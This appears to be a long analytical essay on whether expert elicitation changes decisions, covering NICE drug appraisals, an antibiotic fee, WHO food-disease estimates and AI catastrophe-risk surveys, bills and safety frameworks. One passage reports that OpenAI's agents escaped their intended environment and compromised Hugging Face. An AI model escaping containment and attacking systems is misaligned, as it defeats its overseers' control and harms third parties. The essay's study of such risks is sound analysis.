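EPA has stopped putting a value on the deaths its rules prevent, but England's health service still considers whether a new medicine's health benefits justify its price when deciding whether to pay for it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appraises dozens of medicines a year in a standard format and publishes most of the papers, so researchers can count how often structured expert judgment appears in them.

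### From a survival estimate to a yes or no

NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poorer health as a fraction of one. The analysts divide a medicine's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings compared with existing treatment. For years NICE normally accepted a cost of up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and it has since announced a rise to £25,000 to £35,000. The limit is flexible, and NICE's earlier decisions imply that a medicine costing £40,000 per QALY had about an even chance of rejection.

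The company that makes the medicine submits a model, an external assessment group of academics critiques it, and a committee decides. The most disputed number is often survival. A cancer trial may follow patients for three years, but the model has to cover the rest of their lives. Analysts extend the trial results with a curve, and several curves can fit the same three years but diverge widely by year ten. Experts can help choose between them.

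Suppose a new cancer drug costs £30,000 more per patient than the old one. It adds 0.9 QALYs per patient if 10 percent of those who take it are alive after ten years, and 1.3 if 20 percent are. The company's survival curve implies 20 percent, or about £23,000 per QALY, and the assessors' curve implies 10 percent, or about £33,000. If the limit is £30,000 per QALY, the drug passes when ten-year survival is at least 12.5 percent. An expert panel's estimate of 15 percent would therefore support approval, and an estimate of 11 percent would support rejection. If the two curves had implied 15 and 20 percent instead, a panel estimate between them would not have changed the decision.

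But a company can also cut its price. If the committee settles on 10 percent, the company can make the drug pass by reducing the extra cost to £27,000. The panel would then have saved the health service £3,000 per patient, but the public record would show only an approval. NICE's discounts are often confidential, so a count of approvals and refusals can miss this influence.

### How often companies use it

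NICE recommended structured protocols for expert elicitation in its 2022 manual. In *Are We SEEing It Yet?*, a review presented in November 2025, Greaves, Goldbacher and colleagues found 15 documents that referred to elicitation in submissions from 2022 to 2025. Five submissions used a structured protocol to estimate quantities such as survival. Another five, all for very rare diseases, used unstructured methods such as interviews. The last five included no elicitation, and the external assessment group recommended it because the missing evidence could significantly affect the medicine's estimated value.

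Structured elicitation appears in about one in ten appraisals overall. Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues (2025, *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*) found it in 4 of 35 cancer appraisals from October 2023 to October 2024. Gupta, Pedder and colleagues (*Addressing Evidence Gaps Through Structured Expert Elicitation*) found it in 6 of 77 appraisals of all kinds over the year to June 2026. It is no more common where it should be most useful. Thurgar, Hopmans Galofre and colleagues (*Structured Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Estimates in NICE Appraisals*) identified 47 recent appraisals in which long-term survival was a key issue for the committee. Companies had used structured elicitation to estimate survival in four of them.

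These counts depend heavily on what is considered a structured method. Rupniewska, Mehboob and colleagues, in *Use and Acceptability of Structured Expert Elicitation in NICE Technology Appraisals*, searched NICE's guidance in 2026 and found 29 evaluations that had used one, all but two from the previous five years. Five were in NICE's program for very rare diseases. Robert and Lakhanpal (2025), in *How Has Structured Expert Elicitation Been Used To Provide Evidence*, counted 27 in the same program, apparently because they accepted much looser methods. Even the stricter count includes three evaluations with no information on how the experts were questioned.

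Most of these reviews come from consultancies that help companies prepare submissions, and some urge companies to use the method more. That gives them little reason to undercount its use, so the low numbers are believable.

### What the committees made of it

Committees discussed the elicitation in only 8 of the 29 evaluations that Rupniewska and colleagues found, and in six of those they accepted all or some of the experts' figures. In the other 21, the committee may have relied on the figures without comment or may have ignored them. The published guidance does not show which.

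One of the two failures concerned ibrutinib plus venetoclax, a combination for chronic lymphocytic leukemia. The committee was unsure about the elicitation's methods and results, and the company had used the elicited figures for only one of the treatments it compared. NICE still judged the combination's cost-effectiveness acceptable and approved it, provided the companies kept to agreed commercial terms (NICE's *Recommendations*). In the other case, the committee preferred the assessors' survival curves to the company's, although the company said its experts supported its curves.

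A committee's acceptance of an elicited estimate is also weak evidence that the estimate influenced its decision, because the committee can accept an estimate that agrees with the curve it would have chosen anyway. The reviews record how committees reacted, but not whether the cost per QALY would have crossed the limit without the elicited figure.

NICE approved all four cancer medicines in Forsyth and colleagues' review, but this is weak evidence that the elicitations affected its decisions. If NICE approved 80 percent of such medicines regardless of elicitation, the chance of approving all four would be 41 percent.

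The way companies used the answers also suggests a modest role. Forsyth and colleagues found that companies used the experts' figures mainly to check whether survival curves that analysts had already fitted were plausible. One company compared its curves with the experts' most likely values and seems to have ignored the ranges around them. Only one of the four submissions mentioned training the experts, and none explained how the company had chosen them. A company that controls who takes part and uses the elicitation to check its preferred curve has an obvious interest in the result, and its use of the answers may be close to symbolic.

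Committees may be starting to expect elicitation. Thurgar and colleagues report two appraisals in which the committee called its absence a weakness. Companies may respond by running more panels, but a panel convened to avoid criticism won't necessarily change the estimate.

In March 2025 NICE published detailed guidance on eliciting expert estimates of long-term survival, which two of Forsyth's team helped to write. Dean, Thackray and Reading, in *Has the Introduction of NICE TSD26 Meaningfully Reduced Decision Uncertainty*, found one appraisal that had explicitly followed it by mid-2026. The assessors called its methods robust and accepted three of the company's four survival curves. But the trial had already followed patients long enough to give mature survival data, so the experts had less to add. Dean and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown how much the guidance reduces uncertainty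 about survival.

### An antibiotic and its subscription fee

The effect of elicited figures on a decision is easier to trace when the result sets a payment. Hospitals try to save new antibiotics for infections that resist the older ones, so companies sell very little of them. In a pilot project, England's health service agreed to pay a yearly fee for two new antibiotics regardless of how much it used, and based the fee on their expected health benefits. Woods, Kearns and Schmitt (2025), in *Assessing the Value of New Antimicrobials*, describe how they and other academics estimated those benefits.

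One of the drugs was cefiderocol, whose trials included few patients with the highly resistant infections it was meant for. The analysts therefore relied on laboratory tests of whether the drug stopped the bacteria growing, and had to estimate deaths and days in hospital from the results. For patients whose infection a laboratory had identified, they used formal elicitation, with five to seven experts answering each question. For urgent cases treated before test results came back, they used two published studies.

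Several organizations commenting on the analysis objected to the small number of experts. The committee still accepted laboratory results as a reasonable substitute for patients' outcomes, while acknowledging the uncertainty (NICE's *Committee discussion*). Under the committee's preferred assumptions, the drug's estimated benefit was about 5,400 QALYs over 20 years.

The committee then changed this figure far more than the panel plausibly could have. It thought at least twice as many patients would benefit, so it doubled the total. It then added 50 percent for benefits missing from the model, such as having a drug in reserve if resistance spread, which brought the total to 16,200 QALYs, three times the model's figure. The committee reached both adjustments by discussion, without an elicitation protocol or a published range of individual estimates.

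It assigned at least 970 QALYs to each year of a ten-year contract. At the evaluation's rate of £20,000 per QALY, that is worth about £19 million a year. Woods and colleagues say such a figure can set the maximum appropriate payment and a starting point for negotiations. The contracts took effect in July 2022.

No threshold applies here, so every change in the estimate matters a little. If different answers from the experts had lowered the modeled benefit by 10 percent, and the committee had made the same adjustments, the starting figure would have been about £2 million a year lower. The estimate did not bind the negotiators, so they could have settled on the same fee anyway. This is still closer to instrumental use than any of the ordinary appraisals, because the elicited figures were part of the calculation from the start and were available before the negotiation they were meant to inform.

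### Why analysts find it difficult

*Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (Soares, Sharples and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 21 cost-effectiveness studies that had used elicitation. Nearly all the experts were clinicians, and researchers often recruited them from among their own collaborators or on colleagues' recommendations. Panels had 2 to 23 members. Many clinicians had little training in statistics, so analysts had to ask about things a doctor might see, such as how many patients in a group would relapse, and convert the answers into the quantities the model needed.

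That conversion can understate how uncertain the total benefit is if the model treats related answers as unrelated. For example, a doctor who is optimistic about survival may also be optimistic about relapse. Seven of the 21 studies raised this issue, but three of those did nothing about it. Soares and colleagues suggest that doubts about which methods to use may be a main reason so few analysts elicit probabilities formally.

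A professional society for health economists later set up a task force to advise on the choice. Its report, *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), concluded that many past studies had documented their methods poorly. It cites a review of 25 company submissions to NICE from 2018 and 2019, which found that experts had contributed to 23 of them and informed 173 figures. Only four submissions gave specific details, such as the questionnaire. A committee that cannot see how a company questioned its experts has good reason to give their answers little weight.

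The task force compared five protocols without naming a best one. It suggested which might suit particular circumstances, often mentioning one that several of its own members had developed for health care. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* explains the reasoning behind that protocol, in which experts answer individually and usually receive equal weight.

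### When the method made no difference

Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, tested whether the choice of elicitation method affects the conclusion. They used a published model comparing degarelix and triptorelin, two hormone drugs for advanced prostate cancer. Triptorelin causes an early surge of testosterone that can lead to spinal cord compression. Nobody had good data on what share of men with this complication would be left paraplegic, so the original analysts had treated every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely.

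Six specialists estimated the share in two ways. In one, they placed 20 crosses on a grid to show where they thought the true value lay. In the other, they gave a lowest, highest and most likely value, then a probability for each of four ranges in between. The researchers combined each set of answers twice, once with equal weights and once with weights based on a single seed question.

The average share varied from 9 to 19 percent, depending on the method. The weights were erratic. With the grid, two experts together received more than 90 percent of the weight, and they gave opposite answers to the key question.

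None of this affected the conclusion. The cost of degarelix was about £134,500 per QALY in the original model and between £162,600 and £175,500 with the four combined estimates. Even the original figure would have had to fall by more than three-quarters to reach £30,000. The researchers also calculated that removing all the uncertainty in the model before choosing a drug was worth about £35 per patient at first and £5 to £9 after the elicitation. The panel had therefore removed most of the uncertainty, but there was very little to gain from doing so.

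The method didn't matter for one drug whose cost was far above the limit. In the invented cancer example, a gap as wide as the one between 9 and 19 percent would have changed the answer.

### Food's share of disease

Many infections that people catch from food also spread through water, animals or other people, and health records seldom show which route was responsible. Between 2011 and 2013, the World Health Organization therefore had panels of experts estimate how much of each disease came from food, and used the Classical Model to combine their answers. The estimates helped it calculate that unsafe food caused about 600 million illnesses and 420,000 deaths in 2010, figures it published in 2015.

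The experts' answers strongly affect such a total. If a germ causes 100 million illnesses a year, raising food's share from 30 to 45 percent adds 15 million foodborne cases. But nobody has promised to act when a global total reaches a certain level. The total can persuade governments that the problem is large, which is conceptual use. A food agency choosing between better meat inspection and cleaner water would need the shares for its own country, along with the cost and likely effect of each measure.

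The European Food Safety Authority developed a version of Delphi that has also been used in medicine. It collects probability distributions from experts and averages them after a fixed number of rounds, instead of waiting for consensus. The task force describes a study that used it to ask three melanoma specialists how often the cancer would spread in certain ways.

### Deadlines and the pandemic

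Formal elicitation can also fail to influence a decision because it takes too long. Grigore and colleagues invited 27 specialists, and 15 never replied. The seven doctors they interviewed took a median of about a week to answer the invitation, and were interviewed a median of 98 days after receiving it. The interviews lasted 28 minutes on average, so nearly all of the delay came from recruiting and scheduling.

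Officials had much less time than that during the COVID-19 pandemic. The UK confirmed its first cases on January 31, 2020. Specialists invited that day who responded at the same pace would typically have been interviewed around May 8, more than six weeks after the prime minister announced a national lockdown on March 23. On May 10 he said that some primary school classes in England could return from June 1 at the earliest. That was 22 days away, the same as the median wait in the prostate cancer study between a doctor agreeing to take part and being interviewed.

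Specialists would surely respond faster in an emergency. New Zealand's volcano team already had a moderator, a list of members and a standard question, and it produced its estimate the day after Whakaari erupted in 2016. A government that has to recruit strangers and write the questions will be slower, and it will often have the least time when uncertainty is greatest.

The task force suggests that when time is short, experts should answer individually and the analyst should combine their answers by formula, because convening a group and reaching agreement takes longer. It also warns that elicitation can come too early. For example, experts may not have observed a new virus for long enough to give useful estimates of its infection rate. A few months later, surveys and hospital data may have answered the question. An elicitation about a new disease is therefore most useful between the first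 informative cases and the first good measurements, which may be only weeks apart.

Lack of time is a weaker excuse in medicine. Companies know long in advance that NICE will ask about survival, and can hold an expert panel before they submit. Dean and colleagues attribute the slow uptake of NICE's guidance to the time and money it takes, but for a company this is mostly a matter of priorities.

A late result can still be useful if officials will face the same choice again. England's primary schools reopened to some classes in June 2020 and to everyone in September, then closed to most pupils again in January 2021. A panel that reported in July would have been too late to inform the first decision but could have informed the other two. EPA's study of fine particles came too late for the 2006 standard but in time for dozens of later rules.

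## AI risk surveys and what governments did

Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly asked AI specialists how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe. Governments began writing AI laws in the same period, so the answers could have influenced those laws. Any influence is harder to trace than in medicine, where NICE publishes the cost per QALY it normally accepts. None of the governments discussed here has said how probable an AI catastrophe would have to be before it restricted the technology.

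Only one of the five main surveys, a Delphi study from 2026, follows an established elicitation protocol. Another is a standing panel of forecasters. The other three are questionnaires, and two of those report how many people agreed with a statement, not how likely they thought an event was.

### A quarter of an hour each

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the best-known survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. The researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 percent. In 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, still described the 2024 results as coming soon in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the method.

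Respondents each spent about 15 minutes on the survey, whereas EPA's twelve experts on fine particles each gave interviews of about eight hours. Respondents had no training or discussion and answered no seed questions. Grace and colleagues did test the effect of wording, which few elicitations do, by randomly assigning respondents to one of three versions of the question about extinction.

| Event whose probability respondents gave | Answers | Median | Mean |
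|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable, but the median estimate for it is twice as high. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace also acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, since some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments.

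The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. As with the five experts in the invented volcano town, the choice of average could change the decision. An official with a threshold of 8 percent would act on the mean answer to the first question but not on the median.

Wording had larger effects on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the date was 2116. For tasks, respondents asked for the probability by a fixed year put the 50 percent date 34 years away, and those asked for the year at a fixed probability put it 17 years away.

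The Forecasting Research Institute found a far bigger effect in work published in 2023. According to the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they saw examples of rare events, such as a death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues note that these respondents were college graduates, not AI researchers.

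Grace doubts that AI researchers write 5 percent when they mean a tiny probability. Someone who wanted a very small whole number would write 0 or 1, and many respondents gave 10 percent or more. Respondents who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers than the rest. These are good reasons to think that respondents meant what they wrote, but not that their estimates were accurate.

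Critics have also questioned who answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports concerns about the framing of the questions and about AI Impacts' funding, some of which came from organizations that promote effective altruism, a movement known for worrying about AI. Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95 percent of those who began the survey reached the end, and that the median was also 5 percent among people who had given the subject little thought. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that researchers who are optimistic about their field may be overrepresented, which could lower the risk estimates.

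The audience at a Harvard event on AI and existential risk is probably a better example of strong self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer to nearly the same question the researchers were asked was in the 40 to 60 percent band.

### A standing panel and a Delphi study

The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. In 2025 it started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in past forecasting contests. The institute's report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), justifies the project partly by noting that policymakers routinely consult experts.

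In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progressed slowly, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median estimates for the same dates were 1 percent and 10 percent.

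Two conditional estimates are more useful than one overall figure to a government considering whether to slow AI down. But the gap between them does not measure the benefit of a slowdown policy, because a law might fail to slow progress, and a world with slow progress might differ from one with faster progress in many other ways. The scenarios are also disputed. In a discussion of titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, one critic says the institute revised an earlier report after objections to how it had presented a scenario question. The critic still thinks the "slow" scenario assumes very fast progress, which could push people's answers upward.

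LEAP can test its experts because it repeats its surveys and asks about near-term events. In April and May 2026, it asked them how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that one model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The forecast looked too low, since more than seven months of the year remained. The institute could use questions like this one as seeds, but someone who predicts benchmarks well may have no special insight into catastrophes.

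The Delphi study is closer to the methods that EPA and the nuclear industry used. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included harms such as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy.

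The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if organizations and governments added no new safeguards. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, had the highest estimate, at 21.5 percent. With what the researchers called pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10 percent, though all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

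These figures are hard to reconcile with one another and with LEAP's. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at a 10 percent chance and the rest at 5 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be about 89 percent. The risks overlap, so the panel may have believed the overall chance was much lower. But LEAP's median expert gave at most a 25 percent chance, by 2031, of an AI-driven event that killed as few as 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The Delphi panel gave nearly that probability to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone.

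Part of the gap arises because LEAP asked about an event, while the Delphi scale also covered gradual and intangible harm. Saeri and colleagues also report means, while LEAP reports medians. The $100 billion mark is also lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five such years would exceed it. An expert who added up several years of AI-assisted fraud could reach the top level without imagining a sudden disaster. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10 percent line, and they do not offer that line as a threshold for action.

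### Surveys that asked for opinions

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of experts about thresholds, the levels of risk, capability or computing power at which an AI developer should have to take further measures. Of the 379 people invited, 166 (44 percent) took part. They rated their agreement with 98 statements on a five-point scale.

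The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to check them, and that companies might underestimate risks to stay below the thresholds. They disagreed about how to set the levels. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea and so may have implied that they were.

This survey had an unusually direct route to governments. Three of its six authors worked at OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and most of the people they invited were in its expert network. But the timing limits what the published results could have influenced. The paper appeared in August 2025 and already cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in which thresholds play a key role. The researchers may have shared their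 findings with the code's drafters earlier, but agreement ratings could only have supported using thresholds, not shown where to set them.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts to predict the state of AI and its governance in 2035. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that only 5 percent expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI, and more than 70 percent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. Their summary gives no response rate. If these experts are right about how governments behave, estimates made before an accident will have limited influence.

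Another large survey seems to contradict AI Impacts. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024 to test whether the public debate, with its extreme promises and threats, represents researchers' views. They asked an open question about what worried respondents most. Existential threats were not the main answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 percent of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9 percent thought the reverse.

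Each side of the debate about extinction can now cite a survey of thousands of AI researchers, but the two surveys could both be right. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, worry more about misinformation that is already spreading, and expect AI to do more good than harm. In AI Impacts' survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and more respondents were concerned about the spread of false information than about any other scenario. Grace fairly criticizes the rival survey for its 4 percent response rate, although AI Impacts' 15 percent also leaves out most of the field.

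### What the numbers could change

The cost-loss rule gives a rough idea of which decisions depend on these estimates. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and a government values each life at $1 million, for a total loss of $8 quadrillion. Suppose also that a $10 billion research program would remove one-hundredth of the risk. The program is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 8,000.

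The tournament's 3 percent and AI Impacts' 5 and 10 percent are all hundreds of times higher than the threshold, so the differences between them would not affect the decision. None of them would change the decision of an official who already guessed 1 in 1,000. The surveys would be valuable to an official who had assumed the risk was practically zero. Grace makes a similar case for them, arguing that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that the answers show otherwise. The 1 in 15 million estimate is below the threshold, so that wording effect would affect the decision.

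A pause in AI development is a harder case. Suppose it costs $10 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk. It would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were above 1.25 percent, which is below all the surveys' medians but not far below the tournament's estimate. If rival countries kept developing AI, the pause might remove only a thousandth of the risk. The threshold would then be 125 percent, so no probability could justify the pause.

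The US administration's argument against a pause is about how much it would achieve. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Treasury's position, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), was that the United States can't pause because the Chinese won't. A survey that put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent instead of 5 would not rebut that argument.

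An elicitation could instead ask about the effects of a policy. The Delphi study came closest, because its experts rated each risk with and without mitigations. But "pragmatic mitigations" are not a specific policy that a legislature could enact, so the comparison shows only that the experts expected some package of measures to help.

### What lawmakers cited

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has sponsored the US bills that respond most directly to the kind of catastrophe the surveys ask about. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a draft from March 2026, would halt data center construction until Congress passed safeguards. Its first finding is that leading experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences from unchecked AI. Sponsors write findings to justify a bill to other members, so this use of expert opinion is mainly symbolic,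 although the same warnings may have persuaded Sanders himself. The word "warned" also fits signed letters and public statements better than the median of a questionnaire.

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His Senate office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, points to the frightening news stories about technology companies that appear nearly every day. In a post quoted in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), Sanders also justified the bill by saying that the industry's own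 leaders admit they cannot control what they are building.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, mentions no survey and no probability of catastrophe. The bill would ban any system that matched or exceeded human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. By the counterfactual test, surveys of AI researchers probably did not change the bill, because its sponsors could have given the same reasons without them.

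The bill would still create a use for elicitation. Somebody would have to judge whether a system could overthrow a government, or whether its developer could easily modify it to match human abilities, and direct measurement could not safely settle either question. The summary provides for an advisory board of independent experts but does not explain how the board would reach its conclusions. If Congress passed the bill and the regulator relied on a structured panel, the panel's answer could decide whether a company had to destroy a system. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supports a new AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. His objection also does not depend on the probability of catastrophe.

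The clearest citation of a survey comes from outside government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to halt the race to build such systems. It cites AI Impacts' finding that 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. The same survey found a median estimate of 5 percent, and 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. The choice of the most alarming of these figures suggests symbolic use, by people who had already made up their minds. The proposal also quotes estimates from individual company leaders, including a 10 to 25 percent chance of civilizational catastrophe from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. A newspaper reader is more likely to remember an estimate like his than a median.

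LEAP's median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on June 10, 2026. Two days later, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The directive did not count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models. The experts were predicting what governments would do, and their estimate could not have informed this decision because the institute published the results after the directive, which they mention.

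### One sentence and one report

Two other expert assessments gave no probabilities. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published one of them, the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, in 2023. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed the single-sentence statement, which says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organizers said they wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks.

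The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the latest in a series of long scientific reviews. The first was published at a summit of governments in Seoul in 2024, along with a ministerial statement and a set of commitments by AI companies. The review summarizes the evidence and describes where specialists disagree, for example on how soon AI will reach research level in particular sciences, but it does not involve asking a panel for probabilities.

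Nobody appears to have counted how often laws and speeches cite these documents and the surveys, so any ranking is tentative. The one-sentence statement probably spread most widely among campaigners and in the press, because its signatories were famous, it fits in a headline, and it contains no number to dispute. A scientist who puts the risk at 1 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent could both sign it, so it is useless for any decision with a threshold between those figures, and an official who agreed with it could support a ban, a research grant or no action.

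The scientific report had a better route into government because it was part of a process that governments had set up themselves. Its influence is probably conceptual. It gives officials from many countries a common account of the risks that they can use to frame a negotiation without accepting anyone's estimate of how likely the worst outcome is.

Individual warnings can spread even faster. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported two days later that the post had 24.1 million views. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, then said there was a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Readers could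 take "meaningful" to mean 1 percent or 30 percent, and EPA's science advisers had already had the same problem with "likely".

The sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill announced it five days before Coxon's post, so the post cannot have prompted the bill. The post may have helped draw attention to the bill's formal launch on September 23, which ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

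### Setting the agenda or following it

Surveys can influence governments without appearing in any bill. Grace says AI Impacts' first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. It gave journalists and campaigners evidence that people in the field also worried about extinction, years before ChatGPT made AI a mainstream political subject. Some people who later signed statements or advised ministers may have taken the subject more seriously because of the survey. This would be conceptual use, which would leave little trace in official documents.

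The timing of the 2023 edition fits the opposite account better. Grace and colleagues ran it in October, after the extinction statement, and wrote that governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were already beginning to address AI regulation. They published the results in January 2024. By then 28 governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, recognizing an urgent need to manage the risks of advanced AI. The 2022 edition came early enough to influence governments, but its median for extinction was the same as the later one, so officials could have learned from it only what AI Impacts had been reporting since 2016.

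Many officials now have their own views on AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, questioned 111 national security practitioners and policymakers for *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, and most of them expected AI with roughly human-level general abilities within a few years. People who already believe this are more likely to quote another survey of AI researchers than to be surprised by it.

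Researchers' opinions also move with the events that officials are watching. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35 percent of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey that November in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. But earlier that year, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which led OpenAI to pause some of its development work.

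If the same incidents made both researchers and lawmakers more worried, their views would move together even if no lawmaker read a survey. The Montserrat case had the same problem, because the advisory committee and the observatory relied on the same monitoring data. A survey's influence would be easiest to detect where its result contradicted the news, for example if a legislator withdrew a bill after learning that most researchers considered the danger remote.

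## Elicited estimates and AI companies' release decisions

AI companies decide several times a year whether to release a new model, and many have published conditions for doing so. Twelve companies issued safety frameworks after the 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The frameworks mainly set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company has promised stronger safeguards. An expert panel's influence should therefore be easier to trace in release decisions than in AI legislation, because the companies have stated in advance what would change their decisions.

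However, these thresholds depend on what a model can do, which a company's staff can test without asking anyone for a probability. New Zealand's fieldwork rule used the hourly risk of death, the kind of quantity that panels usually estimate, so a change in the specialists' odds could change who had to approve a trip. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are only inputs to an estimate of risk. Experts could connect the two by estimating how much more harm to expect once a model passes a given test.

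### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, tried this for biology in 2025. It questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios in which language models had gained particular abilities, and for combinations of abilities and safeguards.

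| What the experts assumed | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies guard against jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's restrictions) and the law makes DNA and RNA suppliers screen orders | 0.4% |

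The superforecasters gave similar answers. If the estimates are right, the safeguards would cut the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent and prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, worth about $7.7 billion at the $9 million per life that EPA used. Even if the experts overestimated the effect tenfold, the safeguards would still be worth at least $765 million a year.

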